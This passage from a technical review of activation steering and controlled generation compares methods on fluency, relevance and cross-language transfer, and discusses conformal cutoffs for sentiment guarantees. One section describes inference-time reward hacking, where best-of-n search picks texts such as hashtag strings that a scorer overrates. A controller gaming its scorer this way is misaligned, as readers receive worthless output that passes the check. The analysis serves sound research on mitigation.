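| Difference in means | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |
| ODESteer (follows a learned barrier function) | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.180 |

S-PSR, HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 had nearly the same gain, so their losses in fluency and relevance can be compared directly. HyperSteer lost the least fluency, S-PSR lost the least relevance, and ReFT-r1 lost the most of both. ODESteer lost more than four times as much fluency as the tailored prompt, and its output hardly expressed the concept. This result counts against ODESteer's use of a barrier function, but the test involved adding topics, not avoiding harm or negativity.

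Prompting also has drawbacks. The fixed prompt, which instructs the model to mention the concept even if that makes no sense, produces text that is fluent but often off the subject. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduces A-PSR, a steering method designed to imitate the effect of a prompt. Text steered with A-PSR expressed the concepts almost as strongly as prompted text and lost much less relevance.

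A-PSR expresses concepts more strongly than the tailored prompt but causes more side effects, so the better choice depends on how much each matters to the user. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings of the 11 side effects. In more than 99% of them, no method beat the tailored prompt on both concept expression and side effects. The figure was about 90% when most of the weight fell on a few side effects.

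Steering strengths also transferred poorly to other languages. On the smaller model, prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish raised the fluency loss of the difference-in-means method from 0.26 to 0.58, while its gain in concept stayed the same. The tailored prompt lost less than 0.02 in fluency in either case.

Other comparisons differ on when prompting works better than steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence of 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering matched or exceeded prompting at producing personality traits, but did much worse at imitating public figures. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, prompting did fairly well on two of the seven question types and worse than steering on the others.

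### Is the smallest correction the most fluent?

Cheng and Amo Alonso argue that LiSeCo keeps text natural because it makes the shortest correction that brings an activation into the allowed region. LiSeCo did well on perplexity, but perplexity was their only measure of naturalness. They generated text with a penalty on repeated tokens, which makes the most obvious failures of steering less likely.

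The length of a correction poorly predicts how much readers will notice it. Later layers may amplify a short correction in one direction, while a long one in another direction may have little effect. The shortest correction can also leave the activation with an unnatural length. Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the first number has to be 0. The shortest correction has length 3 and gives $(0, 4)$, which has length 4. A correction of length 3.16 gives $(0, 5)$, which keeps the original length.

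*A Coin Flip Per Token* restores an activation's length in this way and also limits how far it can go along the steering vector. Together, the two measures gave a consistent and sizeable benefit in its tests. But keeping the length is not enough on its own. Yang and colleagues tested a method that rotates activations without changing their length. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by only 0.03 and lowered fluency by 0.07.

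Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the average difference between wanted and unwanted activations is optimal in a different sense. Of all fixed steering vectors, it brings unwanted activations closest to their wanted counterparts in average squared distance. They compared this vector with three others, each computed differently, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and seven behaviors such as refusal. The average difference did best on multiple-choice questions for all seven behaviors and on open-ended questions for four. But GPT-4 rated the open-ended answers only for the behavior, so the study gives no evidence about fluency. In the table above, the same kind of vector has a weak effect and substantially reduces fluency.

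KL divergence is closer to the reader's experience because it measures changes in the choice of words, but it doesn't account for how similar the words are in meaning. If a model is equally likely to write "film" or "movie", blocking one of them produces a divergence of 0.693 nats, even though no reader would notice.

A small KL divergence from the original model limits the damage to fluency when it is measured over whole texts. If half of a model's texts are positive, sampling only from those can at most double the frequency of any kind of text, so clumsy texts that made up 2% of the original output make up at most 4% of the new output. A filter that makes the smallest change at each step gives much weaker protection. If it keeps at least 90% of the probability at every step, it can multiply the probability of a given text by up to $1/0.9$ per token. Over 30 tokens, that factor reaches 23.6,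 which raises the limit on clumsy texts to 47%.

### Acting only when needed

LiSeCo may stay fluent more because it often does nothing. Im and Li found that on questions where the model already favored the wanted answer, adding the average-difference vector lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviors, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector helped overall because it raised the probability of the wanted answer by more on the other questions.

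Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, tested methods that avoid such unnecessary changes. CAST steers only when an activation resembles the unwanted behavior, and DSAS adjusts the steering strength according to a probe. Across a range of strengths, both gave lower perplexity than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. GAPS further restricts steering to entries of the activation that carry information about toxicity and currently look more typical of toxic text. With a fixed limit on lost capability, DSAS reduced the share of Gemma 3 4B's texts that were toxic from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced it to 0.48%.

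These perplexities were measured on existing Wikipedia sentences, not on text that the steered model wrote. They mainly show that the methods have little effect on the model when it reads harmless text. CAST lowered Gemma's perplexity slightly, from 16.06 to 15.88, but this is not evidence that the steered model writes better than the unsteered one.

Averages can also hide how much fluency the corrected texts lose. Suppose steering lowers a text's fluency by 2 points and 10% of texts need it. Steering every text lowers the average by 2 points. A perfect gate, which steers only the texts that need it, lowers the average by only 0.2, but each corrected text still loses 2 points. A controller with a guarantee has to correct these texts, so their fluency should be reported separately. Miyaoka and Inoue's experiment comes close to doing this, because it used only openings that the model had continued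 badly without the filter. In that experiment, blocking only negative scores barely changed naturalness.

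## When a satisfied score is not the intended property

A controlled text can read well and pass its scorer but still seem gloomy to a reader. At most settings of Miyaoka and Inoue's filter, GPT-5-mini rated the texts below 4 out of 10 for positiveness, even though every token had passed the filter. Limiting the score controls what readers see only if the scorer tracks their judgment and the guarantee's conditions hold in use.

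### When positive texts are rare

Suppose a scorer accepts 95% of positive texts and 10% of all others, and a system draws texts from the model until one passes. If 40% of the model's texts are positive, then out of 1,000 texts, 380 positive ones and 60 others pass. So 60 of the 440 accepted texts, or 14%, are not positive. If only 10% of the model's texts are positive, 95 positive ones and 90 others pass, and 49% of the accepted texts are not positive. In general, if a share $p$ of texts is positive and the scorer accepts a share $a$ of those and a share $b$ of the rest, then

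$$P(\text{not positive} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{b(1-p)}{ap + b(1-p)}$$

| Positive texts before control | Accepted texts that are not positive | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 14% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 49% | 5.4 |
| 1% | 91% | 9.2 |

The formal guarantee is the same in every row because each released text has passed the scorer. Passing is the weakest evidence of positive sentiment for prompts such as complaints, where the model is least likely to write positive text. The attempt counts in the last column can also be misleading. If 1% of the output is the right kind of text, finding one should take 100 attempts on average, but this system stops after about nine because it has usually accepted a wrong text by then.

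If a stricter cutoff accepts 80% of positive texts and 1% of the others, the share of accepted texts that are not positive falls from 49% to 10%, and the average number of attempts rises from 5.4 to 11.

Kotte found a similar pattern in models' confidence in their own answers. Across eight datasets, average confidence stayed between 74% and 97%, while actual error ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the datasets where they were most often wrong.

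### Where sentiment classifiers disagree

Negation, sarcasm and mixed opinions can all make a scorer's rating differ from a reader's judgment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives the example "Not too bad actually", where the word "bad" misleads any method that ignores context. Ahmed and colleagues mention "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky although no single word is. In one text from Pynadath and Zhang's comparison, praise for chicken as "a good source of protein" is followed by complaints about the fat and salt, so readers could reasonably call the text positive, negative or neither.

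In that comparison, texts from Pynadath and Zhang's method averaged 0.992 on the guiding classifier and 0.894 on the second Yelp classifier. When two classifiers score the same text, their errors must add up to at least the difference between their scores. The two classifiers' average errors on these texts therefore add up to at least 0.098, so at least one classifier is off by an average of 0.049 or more, however readers would rate the texts. Even if the two had agreed, both could have been wrong, because classifiers trained on the same data can share mistakes.

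High scores can also come from piling up praise. For the opening "The horse", LM-Steer wrote "The horseman delivers a stunningly beautiful, wonderfully lyrical, beautifully tender, powerfully moving", which breaks off before the noun these adjectives describe. Yet LM-Steer had the highest average score on the second Yelp classifier.

A better toxicity score from the guiding classifier only partly carried over to Perspective API, an outside toxicity scorer. The classifier's average score, where lower is less toxic, was 0.057 for Pynadath and Zhang's method and 0.065 for BOLT. Perspective API rated 6.8% of the texts toxic for both methods, although the worst text per prompt was less toxic with Pynadath and Zhang's.

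The guiding classifier's role in generating the text is a reason to distrust it as a measure of the text's sentiment, but Ahmed and colleagues give that role as their reason for treating it as the ground truth.

### Searching for the scorer's mistakes

The harder a controller searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find texts that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

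Overrating alone doesn't make further search harmful. Suppose a text's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 texts then has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. With 100 texts, these averages rise to 3.5 and 1.8, so the chosen text is better even though its score overrates it by more.

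The outcome is different if the errors cluster among the highest scores. Suppose readers agree with a scorer's ranking except for the top 5% of texts, which are strings of cheerful hashtags that they consider worthless. Every other text has a quality equal to its percentile, from 0 to 0.95. Best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ texts and keeps the one with the highest score, then gives:

| Texts drawn | Average percentile of the chosen text | Average quality | Chance of a hashtag text |
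|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 92% |

When the system picks the highest-scoring text, quality peaks with four texts to choose from and then collapses as more are added, while the score keeps rising. A system that accepts the first text scoring in the top half would release a hashtag text 10% of the time, no matter how long it was willing to search. This favors controllers that accept a passing score over those that seek the highest one.

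Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, average quality has at most one turning point as the search for high scores intensifies. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "inevitable" in their abstract, but their theorem allows all four patterns, and which one occurs depends on where the scorer's errors are.

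In one experiment, researchers had a small model write 60,000 replies to a single prompt, then deliberately introduced errors by reversing the relation between score and quality for the top-scoring replies only. As expected, quality rose and then fell. In a more realistic test, they treated the scores from AlpacaRM, a scorer trained on human preferences, as the true measure of quality. They trained much smaller scorers on AlpacaRM's judgments, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used the smaller scorers to choose among up to 12,600 replies for each of 800 prompts. Quality again rose and then fell in some of the runs. They still used a model in place of human judgment, and they tested general quality, not sentiment.

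One remedy is to select less strongly for high scores. *Soft best-of-$n$* draws one of the $n$ texts at random with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{score}}$. At $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the score, and for very large $\lambda$ it becomes ordinary best-of-$n$. When the scorer's errors affected only the top 5% of replies, the best value of $\lambda$ improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50. The algorithm for finding that value needs a sample of true ratings, so it reduces dependence on the scorer only by using a more accurate source of ratings.

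### When steering works in reverse

The effect of changing activations on the text can also vary between inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. For each set, they added a difference-in-means vector at one layer and measured how the gap between the raw scores of the wanted and unwanted answers changed.

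The average effect was in the right direction, but the gap moved the wrong way for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. This doesn't always change the answer. If the gap shrinks from 5 to 4, the wanted answer's probability relative to the other falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. But a guarantee has to cover every input, so a push that moves the gap the wrong way on some inputs can't provide one.

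Braun and colleagues built the vectors from seven kinds of prompts, and none clearly did better than the others, even though some of the resulting vectors were almost perpendicular. The behavior being steered mattered more than the kind of prompt. Steering worked best when the activation differences for individual examples pointed the same way. Suppose two examples have the differences $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, which describes neither of them well.

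Steering also worked better when activations with and without the behavior were well separated along the steering vector. One measure of this separation is $d'$, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within each group. If both groups are normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between the averages classifies 98% of examples correctly at $d' = 4$ but only 69% at $d' = 1$. By the same calculation, the 80% accuracy of LiSeCo's sentiment probes corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.7.

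*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports that simple separation measures strongly correlate with steering success across diverse settings, even after accounting for the layer and dataset. An operator can therefore check the separation before relying on a vector. The check predicts which properties will be hard to steer, but not which individual texts steering will fail on.

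Results also vary by model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models didn't improve, and some got worse.

When Yang and colleagues tested steering in four languages besides English, most methods lost more relevance and fluency than in English. The next table gives some results for Gemma 2 2B, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 2. "Gain kept" compares the improvement in a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency with the improvement in English.

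| Method | Concept gain, English → other | Relevance loss, English → other | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS (a learned flow of activations) | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 43% |

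Someone who measured only the concept would conclude that HyperSteer works equally well in all five languages.

### Setting the cutoff from people's labels

One repair is to stop trusting the scale of the score and use people's labels to decide which scores are good enough. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general method for this. For sentiment, it could work as follows:

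1. The operator collects $n$ prompts, and the system writes one text for each.
2. People label each text as positive or not, and the scorer scores it.
3. For any cutoff $\lambda$, the system would release texts that score at least $\lambda$ and withhold the rest. A *failure* is a released text that people labeled as not positive.
4. The operator picks the lowest cutoff at which the number of failures $k$ satisfies

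$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate. With $n = 999$ and a target of 5%, the condition is $k + 1 \le 50$, so at most 49 failures are allowed. In practice, the operator ranks the texts that people rejected by score and sets the cutoff just above the 50th highest. With fewer than 19 labeled texts, even zero failures would not be enough, and the system would have to withhold everything.

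The extra 1 covers the next text, whose label is not yet known. If at most 49 of the 999 other texts fail, then at most 50 of all 1,000 fail, whatever the new label is. The chosen cutoff is therefore at least as strict as the lowest one that allows at most 50 failures among all 1,000. Under that lowest cutoff, the new text is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of failing is at most 5%. A stricter cutoff cannot raise this chance.

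The general version replaces failures with any loss between 0 and $B$ that never increases as the cutoff gets stricter. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the labeled texts, the condition is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The proof does not require an accurate scorer. If 60% of the texts are not positive and the scores are random, the method still works, but the system can release only about 8% of its texts. People's labels replace the earlier premise about human judgment. The proof instead assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new text could equally well have appeared anywhere in the labeled sample.

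### What the 5% counts

The limit on the failure rate applies to all prompts, including those for which the system withholds its text. If the system releases a fifth of its texts, a 5% limit allows up to a quarter of the released texts not to be positive.

A limit on the failure rate among released texts would be more useful, but the simple proof doesn't cover it. As *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains, releasing one more correct answer lowers that rate and releasing one more wrong answer raises it, so the loss can rise or fall as the cutoff changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with such losses, their method can miss its target by almost any amount.

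Kotte tests cutoffs from strictest to loosest and stops at the first that fails. With the simplest of his bounds and 90% confidence, a cutoff that releases 1,000 of the labeled texts passes only if the observed failure rate is at least 3.9 percentage points below the target, so a 5% target allows at most 11 failures. The best of his three bounds is less demanding, but at strict targets he could still certify only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target he examined.

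The 5% is also an average over possible sets of labeled texts. With 999 labels, the true failure rate for a given set would usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half of all sets would produce a rate slightly above 5%. Chen and colleagues instead aim for a cutoff that meets the limit with 95% confidence.

### Tests on generated text

Chen and colleagues tested their version on replies by Llama 2 7B to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human raters, and a copy of it retrained on a biased sample as the machine score. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.57 and 0.78, depending on the copy. The toxicity of the worst replies stayed within the limit on held-out prompts even at 0.57, and the system had to draw fewer replies when the correlation was higher. The experiment supports the calibration method, but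 it doesn't show how well a cutoff works with human raters, who may disagree with one another.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) calibrates how far a system may rely on a primary model before it defers to a more cautious "guardian" model. The guardian's scores define the risk, so any mistake in those scores carries over to the certificate.

Filters that remove doubtful claims can also leave replies incomplete or unhelpful. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) therefore calibrates the distribution the model samples replies from, conditioning it on a region of high-confidence text. This resembles sampling from texts that have a given property, except that labeled data determine the region's boundary.

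### When the prompts or the controller change

A change in the prompts breaks exchangeability. With the scorer that accepts 95% of positive texts and 10% of others, the system releases a text that isn't positive for 6% of prompts when 40% of the model's texts are positive. If users then send more complaints and only 10% of the model's texts are positive, that rate rises to 9%, and the share of released texts that aren't positive rises from 14% to 49%. The scores alone might not reveal this, so the operator has to keep labeling new texts.

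Feedback can adjust the cutoff as labels arrive. For a 5% target, the controller could raise the cutoff by 0.95 of a step after each failure and lower it by 0.05 of a step after each prompt without one. These changes balance when one prompt in 20 leads to a failure. Kotte tested such a loop with seven step sizes, and each missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers between datasets, just as the fixed cutoffs had. One reason is that the loop counts withheld answers as successes, while the target was the error rate among released answers. The formula in the paper also has the wrong sign and would loosen the cutoff after a failure. If the code has the same mistake, the experiment is a poor test of feedback.

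A monitor that received the correct answer for every prompt, including those where the system withheld its answer, certified none of the 16 transfers. This was correct because the model's error rate exceeded the target.

Controllers cause the same problem when they change the texts. A cutoff calibrated on a model's ordinary output doesn't apply to texts that a controller has pushed toward high scores. Suppose the push raises the share of non-positive texts that pass from 10% to 50%. With 40% of the texts positive, the share of accepted texts that are not positive rises from 14% to 44%. The operator can restore the guarantee by labeling texts produced with the controller at its final settings. Any later change to the strength, the scorer or the model requires new labels.

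The labels can also be used to choose the controller's strength, but the basic theorem then requires that a stronger setting never turn a text that readers accept into one they reject. Steering that backfires on a third of inputs violates this requirement, and so does raising $n$ past its peak in best-of-$n$. Angelopoulos and colleagues get around this by counting a text as a failure if it fails at the chosen strength or any greater one. This restores the guarantee if the strongest setting is always safe, for instance because it withholds every text. But if the settings just below that one ruin most texts, those failures also count against every weaker setting, and the procedure may have to choose the setting that withholds everything.
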